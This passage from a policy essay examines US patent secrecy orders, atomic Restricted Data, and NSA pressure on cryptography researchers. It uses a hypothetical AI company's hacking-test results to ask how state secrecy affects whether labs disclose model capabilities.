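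The mildest secrecy orders prohibit export but let the inventor share the idea for legitimate business purposes, while the strictest treat the application as a classified document. Under a strict order, Larkfield could keep using its tool in-house but could not license it, show it to new investors or file for a patent abroad. An examiner would still assess the application, but the patent office would withhold the patent even if the tool deserved one.

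Anyone who knowingly breaks an order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both, as the patent firm Sierra IP Law explains in *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. The Commissioner may also treat the application as abandoned, and the inventor then loses any claim to compensation.

A peacetime order lasts one year, but the Commissioner must renew it each time the agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. Orders can therefore outlast the reason for them. In 1963 the Patent Office imposed one on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles that Conductron made for the F-111 aircraft. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, partly because the company had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap that was expensive to destroy. According to the House committee, the secrecy order stayed in force until February 1975.

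An inventor can petition the Patent Office to lift an order and, if that fails, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor thinks a petition is unlikely to succeed, since the applicant may not know why the agency objected. Protest has sometimes worked better, as it did for cryptographers who received orders in the 1970s. In 1980 the House committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate or tested the Act against the First Amendment. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) still knew of no First Amendment challenge to an order on a private inventor. Nestor argues that such orders may be unconstitutional prior restraints (government bans on speech before it takes place), but that inventors have great difficulty getting a court to hear the argument.

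### The promise of compensation

An inventor under a secrecy order can claim compensation for the losses it causes and for any government use of the invention. Under the wartime law, inventors could be paid only for government use, and the House committee thought that Congress had offered better terms in exchange for keeping secrecy orders in peacetime. If compensation worked well, inventors would lose little money from an order and would have little reason to avoid the Patent Office for fear of one.

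Larkfield would first have to claim compensation from the agency that requested the order. Suppose the agency thought $10 million was fair and Larkfield wanted more. The agency could pay no more than 75 per cent of its figure, or $7.5 million, and Larkfield would have to sue for the rest. In court, it would need to prove how much customers would have paid for a tool it had not been allowed to show them.

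The House committee heard that inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, or about one for every thousand orders that the military's patent board had requested. The department had denied ten and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. One inventor had obtained a private bill in Congress, and the other ten claims were unresolved, half of them in court. The committee concluded that the right to compensation "appears more illusory than real".

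The small number of claims is not strong evidence for that conclusion. Most orders cover inventions that the government owns or paid for, and their inventors often have little to claim. A contractor may still be able to sell the invention to the government, sometimes its only intended customer. The department's handling of the 29 claims is better evidence, because inventors who claimed had little prospect of prompt payment.

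Later cases have not much improved inventors' chances of compensation. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), the Court of Claims accepted that an inventor could seek damages for lost financing, lost licences and demonstrations he could not give, but after a trial he received nothing because his evidence of loss was speculative. In *Hornback v. United States* (1994), a federal appeals court ruled that the Act's procedure was the only remedy, so an inventor could not claim that the order was a taking under the Constitution. Sierra IP Law describes both rulings. Two inventors who sued the Air Force in May 2014, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, settled in December 2015 for $63,000, according to documents collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

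### How many inventors receive orders

The Patent Office reports its figures by fiscal year, which ends in September. A "John Doe" order is a secrecy order on a private inventor whose work the government neither funded nor owns. The table gives the most recent official counts, from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | Orders lifted | New John Doe orders |
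|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

New orders nearly tripled in 2024, but none was a John Doe order. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356, and 145 were export restrictions, the mildest kind. The increase therefore doesn't suggest that the government had begun to pursue private inventors. The John Doe counts for 2022 and 2024 are much lower than the 39 reported for 2017 (Federation of American Scientists, 2017). A change in how officials label orders might explain part of the difference.

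Figures for 2025 are also circulating. The patent attorney Steve Hansen mentions 6,543 orders in force and 18 new John Doe orders in his video *Your patent sucks* (2026), but he gives no source. The web page *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024) has the same total, with 102 new orders and 30 lifted. Those numbers add up from the official 2024 total of 6,471, but the page is dated before fiscal 2025 began. Until the Patent Office publishes its 2025 figures, 6,471 is the more reliable count.

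The Patent Office receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). Even the 356 new orders in 2024 amount to about one for every 1,700 applications. John Doe orders averaged 15 a year from 2020 to 2024, or one for every 40,000 applications. The odds of getting an order must be much higher for a private inventor who works on radar or encryption, but outsiders can't calculate them without the classified list.

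### Publish, file or stay silent

The House committee wrote that a private inventor could go public "without ownership protection" or seek a patent and risk "Government confiscation". A third choice is secrecy. Larkfield could keep its debugging tool as a trade secret and use it to test its own models. It would have no protection if a rival invented the same tool, but the government could not impose a secrecy order, because an order requires a patent application.

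If an inventor doesn't file, p0 in Larkfield's earlier decision, the chance of state control without a report, is zero. All of p1, the chance of state control after filing, then counts against filing. But for most inventors p1 is so small that even a modestly valuable patent is worth the risk. Fear of secrecy orders should mainly deter people who work in a sensitive field and could do without a patent. Many software companies are in that position because they can sell access to a program without revealing how it works.

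US law also lets an inventor publish an idea first and apply for a patent within a year. Nestor argues that the America Invents Act, which took effect in 2013, widened this exception and made secrecy orders less effective. Once an idea is public, an order can't do much good, and the Patent Office can use that argument to dissuade an agency from requesting one. Early publication usually rules out a European patent, but avoiding an order may be worth that loss.

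So a fear of secrecy can make an inventor disclose more, and sooner. Larkfield could similarly publish its twenty-six break-ins before any official could ask for silence. This would protect it against secrecy but not against an export restriction or a takeover, either of which it might provoke. Publishing the method along with the result could also be dangerous.

### Eleven thousand wartime orders

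Secrecy orders are too rare today to show much about how companies respond to them, but during the Second World War they covered about one patent application in 25. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this period to study what companies did after the government made their inventions secret.

Under a law of July 1940, officials from four wartime agencies reviewed applications that examiners had picked out, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough for an order. One reviewer said he asked whether an invention bore directly on the war effort and whether the information could help the enemy. Recipients had no right of appeal. By June 1945 the Patent Office had issued 11,182 orders, and in the peak year they covered 61 per cent of the radar patents and 71 per cent of the cryptography patents in Gross' data. The office lifted nearly all of the orders on 30 November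 1945, but two cryptography applications stayed secret until 2000.

Gross calculated the share of each patent owner's filings from 1940 to 1945 that became secret, then tested whether owners with a high share were less likely than those with a low share to patent anything after the war. Simply comparing each company's patents before and after its first secrecy order would have been misleading, because a company has to file an application to receive an order, and companies tend to file in bursts. Every owner in the main analysis had at least one patent from before 1940 and at least one secrecy order.

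The table gives his estimates in percentage points, measured as changes from 1930–34. They compare an owner whose wartime filings all became secret with one for whom almost none did. A dagger marks an estimate that differs from zero at the 5 per cent significance level. "Contractors" had research contracts with the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of the government's wartime science, and "small" owners had fewer than 20 patents before 1940.

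| Chance of filing any patent | 1935–39 | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In the affected field** | | | | |
| All owners | +17.3 | −27.0† | −30.4† | −24.5† |
| Non-contractors | +8.6 | −39.6† | −38.2† | −25.5† |
| Contractors | +18.4 | +11.9 | +8.8 | +2.6 |
| Small owners | −26.9 | −67.0† | −64.6† | −40.1† |
| Large owners | +13.4 | −21.7 | −18.1 | −17.9 |
| **In any field** | | | | |
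| All owners | +11.8 | −27.2† | −35.8† | −21.1 |
| Non-contractors | +5.9 | −29.4† | −35.3† | −18.6 |
| Contractors | +10.1 | −4.3 | −18.5 | +8.5 |
| Small owners | −22.6 | −47.0† | −50.9† | −31.9† |
| Large owners | +15.7 | −31.1 | −45.1 | −20.0 |

An owner with half of its wartime filings under secrecy orders would thus have been about 13 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than one with almost none. The effect was still clear in the late 1950s, more than ten years after the government lifted most of the orders. Companies that had worked in only one field before the war were especially likely to stop patenting altogether, with a drop of 85 points in the early 1950s.

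Gross found no significant drop among contractors. They had a government customer for their secret work, whereas other companies lost the chance to sell an invention and might get nothing in return. In Larkfield's terms, a government contract is part of B, the benefit of reporting. Contractors could also ask for permission to share an invention with military suppliers, so an order restricted them less. The result suggests that a company's willingness to keep filing depends heavily on whether it can still earn money after the government intervenes.

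The lost sales show up in the catalogues of Du Pont, the chemical company with the most secrecy orders. Gross searched five editions from 1938 to 1956 for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war. In 1944 and 1946, the catalogues contained almost none of the terms from secret patents but about a tenth of those from patents that officials had not reviewed. By 1949 there was no significant difference. The catalogues cover only one company, and customers might have bought a substitute elsewhere, but the timing is consistent with the ban delaying products until the war ended.

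Secrecy also seems to have worked. Gross traced 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents through later patents and millions of scanned books. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from other patents. Use of the words from secret patents jumped that year and stayed higher for at least a decade. The government was also classifying its own research and restricting information in other ways, so the orders don't account for the whole effect. Still, a government worried about a foreign rival could reasonably conclude that secrecy orders are worth using, even though they drive some inventors away.

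### Inventing less or hiding more

A company that files fewer patents may have stopped inventing, or it may be keeping its inventions secret. Only the secrecy is evidence that state control discourages honest disclosure, because it resembles an AI laboratory understating what its model can do. A company that abandons a field is more like a laboratory that stops developing a dangerous capability, which some officials would welcome.

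Gross acknowledges that patent data cannot show whether companies invented less or switched to trade secrets, but he leans towards less invention. He cites research suggesting that large companies respond more than small ones when a change in the law makes secrecy more attractive than patents. If the companies in his study had merely switched to trade secrets, the large ones should have reacted most, but the effects were stronger among small companies, which had fewer other projects to turn to.

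This argument is plausible, but his estimates only partly support the contrast it depends on. Small owners were much more likely than large ones to leave the affected field. The estimates for large owners giving up patents altogether were also substantial, but they were too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the estimates for small owners. The small owners who later received the most orders may also have been in decline already. Their estimate for 1935–39, before any of these orders existed, was −26.9 points in the affected field. That estimate is also imprecise, and the sample as a whole showed no such decline, so it weakens the comparison between large and small owners more than it weakens the main result.

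The long duration of the effect also has more than one possible explanation. Companies that feared further orders had reason to stay away, particularly once Congress made the system permanent in 1951. But a company that had moved its engineers from radar to radios might have stayed with radios because moving back was expensive.

When officials met in August 1945 to discuss ending the wartime secrecy orders, representatives of several agencies feared that a peacetime version would lead inventors to hide their work. These officials ran the system and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults, but their prediction did not rest on any measurement. In 2012, when the Patent Office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to economically important inventions, industry groups similarly warned that inventors would do less research or avoid the patent system, though these groups were also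 lobbying against a rule that would have restricted their members.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues studied how peacetime secrecy orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000 affected other inventors. For each secret patent, they counted citations to the older patents it cited while the order was in force, and compared them with citations to similar patents on which no secret invention had built. They used this indirect measure because nobody outside knew the secret patent existed, so they could not count inventions that built on it. Suppose a secret antenna design builds on an older antenna. If the new design had been public, other engineers might have developed it further and cited the older antenna as well.

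When an order lasted more than three years, the older patent received 41 per cent fewer citations, or 32 per cent fewer with a statistical method better suited to counts. Orders of less than a year made no detectable difference. This makes sense because in those years the Patent Office did not publish applications before granting a patent, so a short order barely delayed publication. De Rassenfosse and colleagues' published article (2024) reports that the effect continued after the orders ended and suggests "a lost generation of inventions".

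They also tested whether the missing inventions might exist but remain hidden. Owners who had already received a secrecy order were the most likely to hide something, but leaving out all their citations barely changed the result. Citations also fell in technical fields where no patent had received an order and inventors had little reason to avoid filing. However, the estimated drop in those fields was about 38 per cent with one method and only 5 per cent with the other.

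These tests make it likely that secrecy prevents some inventions from being made. But most of the inventors had never received an order. They had less to learn from because other people's inventions were kept secret, so the research offers little evidence about how someone who has received an order behaves with their next invention. Gross's study is more relevant to that question. It shows that companies withdrew from the patent system, but it doesn't show how many of them had something to hide.

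Larkfield would find it easier to give up on patents than a wartime chemical company did. A manufacturer without patents risked having its product copied, whereas Larkfield can keep its model on its own servers and sell access. Officials who heard about the model elsewhere could still restrict it. An inventor who tells nobody about an idea is safe from a secrecy order, but the law on nuclear weapons information applies even if the inventor tells nobody.

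## Nuclear information that is secret from its creation

Suppose a Larkfield engineer asks the new model about uranium enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in most reactors and in bombs, and it helps her find a better method than any in use. She has no security clearance, has seen no government documents and has told nobody. Under the US government's traditional reading of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, her notes are already Restricted Data. She could go to prison for sharing them if she had reason to believe they would help a foreign country.

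The Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that officials have declassified or moved to another category. It doesn't mention who produced the data or require anyone to examine them. Quist concludes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that the government has no power to make information Restricted Data, only to release it. An official who reads the engineer's notes checks whether they fit the definition, and if they do, they have been secret since she wrote them.

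| | Secrecy order | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the information secret | A patent application, then an agency's decision | Fitting the definition in the Act |
| Effect of not applying for a patent | No order is possible | None |
| How the secrecy ends | The agency stops asking for it | Officials declassify the information |
| Compensation for the secrecy itself | Available by law, but hard to collect | No provision in the Act |

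### How Congress arrived at the rule

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before the government did. In 1940 American scientists agreed to hold back papers that might help Germany build a bomb. According to Quist, one of these papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists mismeasured graphite and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. But according to the House Committee on Government Operations, a Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed in early 1942 that the leading Western names had vanished from the journals. He guessed why and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb.

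The wartime bomb project kept almost everything secret, and after the war Congress had to decide how much to release. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, would have left basic science free and let officials restrict technical information. His committee dropped this distinction because news of Soviet spying had alarmed its members and the Secretary of War had told them that the Espionage Act did not cover military information discovered by private persons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 therefore kept the whole subject secret until the new Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, decided to release parts of it.

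It is less clear that Congress meant to include private research. In 1947 the Attorney General told the Commission that Congress probably did, but suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin" to remove any doubt. The Commission passed his letter to Congress, which never made the change.

Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could declassify information only if publication would not "adversely affect" the country's defence and security. Quist points out in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* that officials found it hard to call any technical fact useless to an adversary. The 1954 Act changed the test to whether publication would create "undue risk", which allowed officials to weigh the benefits of publication. The Act also let them move information about the military use of weapons into a separate category, which they protect much like other defence secrets.

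In August 1948 the Commission lifted its restrictions on mathematics and on physical and biological research that did not involve fission, weapons or the heaviest elements. If an official did tell Andreessen that the government could classify the mathematics behind AI as it had once classified physics, the threatened secrecy was broader than the precedent for it.

### A duty to report and a promise of payment

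The Act also requires private inventors to disclose certain inventions to the government. Under section 2181 of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy must send the government a complete description within 180 days of first having reason to believe that the invention is useful in this way. Filing a patent application within that time also meets the requirement, because the Patent Office has to show the application to the nuclear authorities.

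Larkfield's engineer would have six months to choose between two ways of telling the same officials. The House committee doubted that this was a real choice. A patent application could lead to a secrecy order, and a report could lead officials to conclude that the invention contained Restricted Data. The law offers some protection by requiring officials to keep the reports confidential, except when they need to disclose them to carry out an Act of Congress or in "special circumstances".

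Nobody can patent an invention that is useful only in an atomic weapon. An inventor can patent something that also has other uses, but the patent gives no rights over its use in weapons. The Act instead requires the government to compensate people whose existing weapons patents it revoked, and section 2187 lets other inventors apply for an award. A Patent Compensation Board hears the claims.

An Energy Department lawyer told the House committee in 1980 that the board had considered 40 applications since its creation, or slightly more than one a year. Two included claims over secrecy orders. The board rejected one, and the other inventor settled for $120,000 and gave the government all rights to the invention. The lawyer did not say how many of the other 38 received anything. The committee's chapter on nuclear secrecy doesn't count the invention reports either, so it doesn't show how many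 inventors obeyed the duty. At least some came forward through the Patent Office, since the department was sponsoring 76 secrecy orders on privately owned patent applications. Such orders lasted 11 years on average.

Small numbers are hard to interpret here, because most nuclear research took place under government contracts and few outsiders had anything to report. But in 1957 V. Lawrence Parsegian, a professor of nuclear engineering, told Congress that classified reactor technology had produced surprisingly few patentable ideas, and he blamed both secrecy and the special patent rules. A patent lawyer, Theodore Kenyon, testified that outsiders "dare not publish an original thought" because only the declassification staff knew for certain what was still secret. Both men wanted Congress to change the law, and neither had measured the effect. Still, a person who can't tell what the law forbids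 has good reason to withhold even things the government would be happy to see published.

### Centrifuges

For its first thirteen years the Commission avoided the problem of private secrets. Companies that wanted classified data had to sign a contract or access agreement whose terms kept their results under control. In 1960 several American companies became interested in the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. The Commission worried that centrifuges might make bomb material cheaply in plants small enough to hide. It also didn't want to shut American companies out of a field where private European companies were making progress.

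Its staff proposed giving companies access to classified centrifuge data. In return, a company would hand over all the technical data it produced and let the government use its inventions in exchange for royalties. The staff then noticed that a company could avoid these terms by not asking for the classified data. The final rule, which took effect in April 1961, applied whether or not a company wanted that data.

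By 1964 the Commission's own contractors were well ahead, and its staff proposed to cut off private access. Quist reports that in the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four companies with permits to stop their centrifuge research, and all four did. Under the terms proposed in 1960, the companies would have kept their inventions and any royalties, but they lost the chance to build a business on those inventions. Neither Quist nor the House committee mentions any payment for the abandoned work.

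The Commission tried for more than five years to write a rule for what it called Private Restricted Data. A history commissioned by the House committee and written by Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, shows how unsure officials were of their powers. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted that Congress would have taken such a drastic step without saying so. The New York City Bar Association called the definition "fragile support" for limiting private people's rights and thought the rule violated the First Amendment. The staff had already rejected a flat ban on sharing private centrifuge research because a ban would make it too obvious that the government might be depriving people of property without paying.

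Companies objected on more practical grounds that, to get permission to share their results, they would have to give a lot of proprietary information to the Commission, which in their experience had not always kept such information from competitors. The Commission dropped the rule in 1969. Larkfield could likewise worry that an official who asks for its test methods might not keep them from competitors.

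### Laser fusion

KMS Industries, a Michigan company, soon presented the Commission with the problem that the abandoned rule was meant to solve. The physicist Keith Brueckner had become interested in using lasers to squeeze and heat a pellet of fuel until its atoms fused. According to Scienceline, the Commission showed no interest when he first described his ideas. KMS's founder, Keeve Siegel, agreed to back him, and in October 1969 Brueckner told the government what he was doing. In an interview for the American Institute of Physics, he recalled going to the Commission's headquarters to tell the Director of Classification in person.

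This time officials were interested, since the research might also help someone design a hydrogen bomb. The Commission had KMS sign a contract that provided no money but imposed its secrecy rules. Under section 2182 of the U.S. Code, the Commission also owns inventions made under its contracts, even if it pays nothing, unless it waives its claim. Brueckner's patent application for fuel pellets was also under a secrecy order from October 1970 to October 1974.

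KMS was still able to continue its work. It formed KMS Fusion in 1971, and by May 1974 the new company had produced the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States, according to the GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress. KMS Fusion then asked the Commission for funding. Brueckner's patent took longer because the Patent Office treated his pellets as an atomic weapon. The Energy Department sided with Brueckner, and in June 1980 a court ruled that the pellets' peaceful uses made them patentable.

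A staff note from the Atomic Energy Commission (1971) is a rare record of how researchers felt about the rules at the time. It describes KMS as apparently content with its contract, though KMS depended on the Commission's goodwill and had little to gain by complaining to it. Another laser researcher, Dr Lubin, said the rules had restricted some of the work he wanted to do. Gulf Energy and Environmental Systems had decided not to put its own money into the field, though it might later ask the Commission to pay for research. Gulf's decision would be consistent with a chilling effect, since secrecy makes an invention harder to sell to anyone but the government. But the note gives no reason for the decision, and laser fusion was unlikely to pay off for any investor.

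### SILEX

Australian scientists developed SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, in 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*. Its owner, Silex Systems, sought an American partner and in 1996 signed an agreement with the United States Enrichment Corporation, which the US government then owned. Laser Focus World's *Laser Isotope Separation* notes that the deal also required a new agreement between Australia and the United States. The US government therefore knew about the technology well before formally ruling on whether it was secret.

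By then the Energy Department had inherited the Commission's powers over nuclear secrets. Public interest groups had criticised the idea of classifying private work, and in 1998 the department adopted a rule in response. Secrecy News (2001) explains that only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary could now classify privately generated information, in writing and with public notice. The rule did not change the Act's definition, but it made the law on private research operate more like a secrecy order, because a named official had to make a decision.

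The first notice, in June 2001, concerned SILEX. An official called the process "non-adversarial". The owners did not contest the result, and they kept the technology. Global Laser Enrichment, the company formed in 2007 to commercialise it, received a licence for a full-scale plant in 2012 but later shelved the project. The company describes SILEX as the only privately owned technology classified under US law. That may be too strong, since the head of the department's classification office told Secrecy News that he remembered at least one other case.

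The centrifuge companies wanted classified data, the laser fusion company KMS wanted permission to continue, and Silex Systems wanted an American partner, so B, the benefit of reporting, was large for each of them. A company that needed nothing from the government and stayed silent would not appear in these records, so we can't tell from them how common silence was. Coming forward led to very different results, as Silex Systems kept a product it could license, while the four centrifuge companies had to stop work. A company deciding in 1969 whether to report would have known about those shutdowns.

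### The Progressive case

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-leaning monthly, asked a freelance writer, Howard Morland, to investigate nuclear secrecy. He spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and interviewing officials (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, *Born Secret*, 1981), then wrote an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government never argued that he had used classified documents.

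The editors sent drafts to several reviewers. One reviewer passed his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the magazine not to print it and then gave it to the Energy Department. Around the end of February 1979, the editors sent the department the article themselves and asked it to check the facts. The department replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. When the editors refused, the government went to court, and on 26 March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication.

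The government argued that Congress had banned the disclosure of Restricted Data, even if Morland had worked it out for himself. It added that facts from public sources could become secret when someone put them together in a revealing way. The magazine replied that the information was already public, that the Act banned "communicating" data but did not mention publishing it, and that its definition of Restricted Data was too broad for anyone to know what it covered.

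Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry. But he found ideas in it that he could not find in public sources, and he thought they might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He compared publication to revealing troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had once suggested the government could prevent. DeVolpi and his three co-authors, physicists who had reviewed a draft and later helped the defence, thought the risk was small. The article had none of the measurements a designer would need, and any country able to use its ideas could have worked out those ideas itself. One of the four still worried that the article might encourage somebody to try.

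The courts never settled the dispute. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a computer programmer, Charles Hansen, included much of the same information in a letter to members of Congress and several newspapers. The government obtained an order against a student-oriented paper in Berkeley on 15 September. The next day another Wisconsin newspaper, *The Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter, and on 17 September the government announced it was dropping the case.

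By suing, the government had also confirmed that Morland was right. To persuade the judge, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown swore that the article correctly described the basic principles of the weapon. Without the lawsuit, a foreign government would have had to guess whether a freelance writer with a few undergraduate science courses had got it right.

The case is probably weaker evidence against asking officials to look at sensitive work than it first appears. The editors asked for a fact-check and got an injunction, a six-month delay and about $250,000 in legal costs. However, Rathjens had already given the department a draft, so it would probably have tried to stop the article anyway. In the terms used for Larkfield, p0 was already close to p1, and the editors' own submission may have done them little harm.

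The threat of prosecution outlasted the injunction, because the government did not rule out charges until September 1980. At a hearing that March, Representative Paul McCloskey asked an Energy Department lawyer whether the department's key weapon was the threat of using the law rather than the law itself. The lawyer said this "may very well be true" but denied that it was a deliberate policy. McCloskey thought government scientists had most to fear, because prosecutors could convict them more easily than private citizens. The department had classified letters in which some of them criticised its handling of secrets. McCloskey predicted that the best scientists would avoid government work. Nobody has tested that prediction, but it rests on a real drawback of working with officials, which Larkfield's staff would face if they accepted clearances.

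Warren's injunction was preliminary, and he did not rule directly on whether information can be secret from its creation. The appeals court heard arguments but never decided the case. This leaves open whether the Act covers research by people with no connection to the government and, if it does, whether the First Amendment allows this. Energy Department witnesses conceded in 1980 that private citizens may possess Restricted Data and that the law does not require them to submit their work for review before publishing it. The duty to report inventions still applies, but it does not cover every fact or theory.

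### A similar rule for AI research

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider a law that would let agencies classify AI research, even from private laboratories, to keep malicious actors from using it. They cite the Atomic Energy Act as precedent and compare advances in algorithms to nuclear science. They think Congress would have to pass new legislation, and that courts would presume it unconstitutional because it would restrain speech in advance. The government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article met that standard. It would be harder to meet for a paper on a better way to train models, since someone would still have to use the method to build a dangerous model and then misuse that model.

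Nuclear weapons were also a comparatively clear subject for Congress to restrict, but by 1963 the Commission's staff had found companies developing equipment that could help make bomb material, even though they were developing it for purposes unrelated to nuclear energy. This kind of overlap is normal in software security, so a law covering "all data concerning" the exploitation of software flaws would cover much of the work that keeps software safe.

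Someone who read Morland's article still needed plutonium, factories and engineers to build a bomb, while someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it. The comparison therefore supports strict protection for weights, and perhaps for training methods, but gives much less support to keeping test results secret. If Larkfield announces that its model broke into twenty-six of forty programs, the announcement doesn't enable anyone else to break into them.

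If a rule made AI research secret from its creation, Larkfield could no longer avoid secrecy by not applying for a patent or by publishing before anyone objected. But officials can enforce secrecy only for research they know about, so Larkfield could still gain by not being noticed. It would also gain less from reporting, because it could not show its best results to customers or outside testers. And the rule would give it an excuse for silence, because if a system card left out hacking tests, readers could not tell whether Larkfield had found nothing, had not looked or had obeyed the law.

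The existing Act may already create this problem in one area. If a model can design a nuclear weapon or improve an enrichment process, a test that draws out this ability could produce Restricted Data, and perhaps an invention that Larkfield would have to report. A company without cleared staff might decide it is safest not to run the test, even though officials would badly want the result. No such statute covers hacking today, and none covered cryptography in the 1970s, when officials who wanted to review academic research often had to ask for it.

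## Review of cryptography research and export controls on encryption

In June 1975 a researcher told Fred Weingarten, who handled computing grants at the National Science Foundation (NSF), that he might be breaking the law by funding work on cryptography. The researcher also worked with the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes codes for the US government and breaks those of other countries, and had heard that only the NSA could fund such work. Weingarten asked the NSF's lawyers to check and stopped making new grants in the field until they replied. Memos collected by the House Committee on Government Operations show that the lawyers answered six days later that they could find no such law, and that the NSA's own legal office knew of none either.

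Until then, governments had been almost the only users of serious ciphers. But banks and other businesses had begun sending valuable data between computers, and university researchers were looking for ways to protect it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Neither man had broken a secrecy law. Yet an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) shows that the agency regarded the technique as classified, although it accepted that they had worked it out without access to classified material. Britain's equivalent agency took the same view, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

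### The NSA asks for control

On 20 April 1977 two NSA officials visited Weingarten's division and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. Weingarten replied that the lawyers had already looked into this, and the visitors remarked that they would have to get a law passed. He agreed to send them grant proposals for comment, but he would not reject a project because of a secret review that gave no reasons. Three weeks later one of the visitors, Cecil Corry, thanked the NSF for agreeing to consider the "security implications" of its grants. The division's director, John Pasta, told his superiors that he had not agreed to this.

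The NSA didn't always recognise the significance of the research it reviewed. It approved a proposal from Ronald Rivest of MIT, who used the grant to help develop RSA, a public-key system that now protects much of the internet's traffic. According to the internal history, the proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". Rivest probably didn't know where the work would lead, so he wasn't playing it down. But the episode shows that a vague description can get past expert reviewers even when nobody intends to deceive them.

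### A warning about arms exports

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. He warned that publishing cryptography research might violate the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which covered technical data as well as weapons and listed cipher machines as munitions. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from the journal *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had written as a private citizen, and a Senate committee later agreed.

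The letter still changed what researchers did. Rivest stopped mailing out copies of the RSA paper on the advice of MIT's lawyers. Hellman had already asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff had refused to tell him. Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, thought publishing was legal but told Hellman that the university couldn't go to jail for him if a court convicted him. Schwartz also advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, because Stanford might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. The students wanted to present anyway, but after talking to their families, they stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them.

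The conference took place in October without trouble and MIT resumed its mailings, so the chilling effect was brief. It was strongest for the people with the least protection. Larkfield's founders can hire lawyers, but an engineer there who wants to publish the twenty-six break-ins may be in a similar position to the students.

In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the arms regulations were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get approval before disclosing cryptographic ideas. They sent their opinion to the President's science adviser, who kept it confidential. A House subcommittee made it public in February 1980. Researchers had spent almost two years worrying about a legal threat that the government's own lawyers considered largely empty, although the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, disagreed with the opinion.

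### The Davida and Nicolai secrecy orders

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device to keep intruders out of computers. A foundation linked to the university applied for a patent in October 1977, and in April 1978 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the NSA's request. Davida first heard of the order by telephone, while several students waiting to see him listened. It required him to name everyone who had received his technical report, although his department's secretary might have sent it to anyone who asked. He worried that he would have to prove he hadn't leaked it.

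Around the same time, Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell. Nicolai accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. Newspapers across the country reported Davida's case, and his university's chancellor protested. The Patent Office lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

Inman blamed Davida's secrecy order on middle managers, who had tried to suppress material that was already public. He had approved Nicolai's order himself after his reviewers disagreed, because he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security". He then required a board of senior staff to approve any further requests. By 1980 the NSA had only seven secrecy orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

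Inman also said that if Davida had published in an academic journal instead of seeking a patent, the question of an order would not have come up. He added that the NSA had given the scrambler valuable publicity, since customers could assume that a device the agency wanted to restrict was good. A company that survives a restriction may therefore recover some of its losses from new customers.

### Adleman refuses the agency's money

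In August 1980 an NSF official told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, that the foundation would not pay for parts of his latest proposal because of an "interagency matter". The next day Inman called to say that the NSA wanted to fund the work itself. Adleman told *Science*, "In the present climate, I would not accept funds from the NSA." He wondered what would happen if the agency wanted to classify his results and he refused. He thought he might lose his funding without a fair way to challenge the decision.

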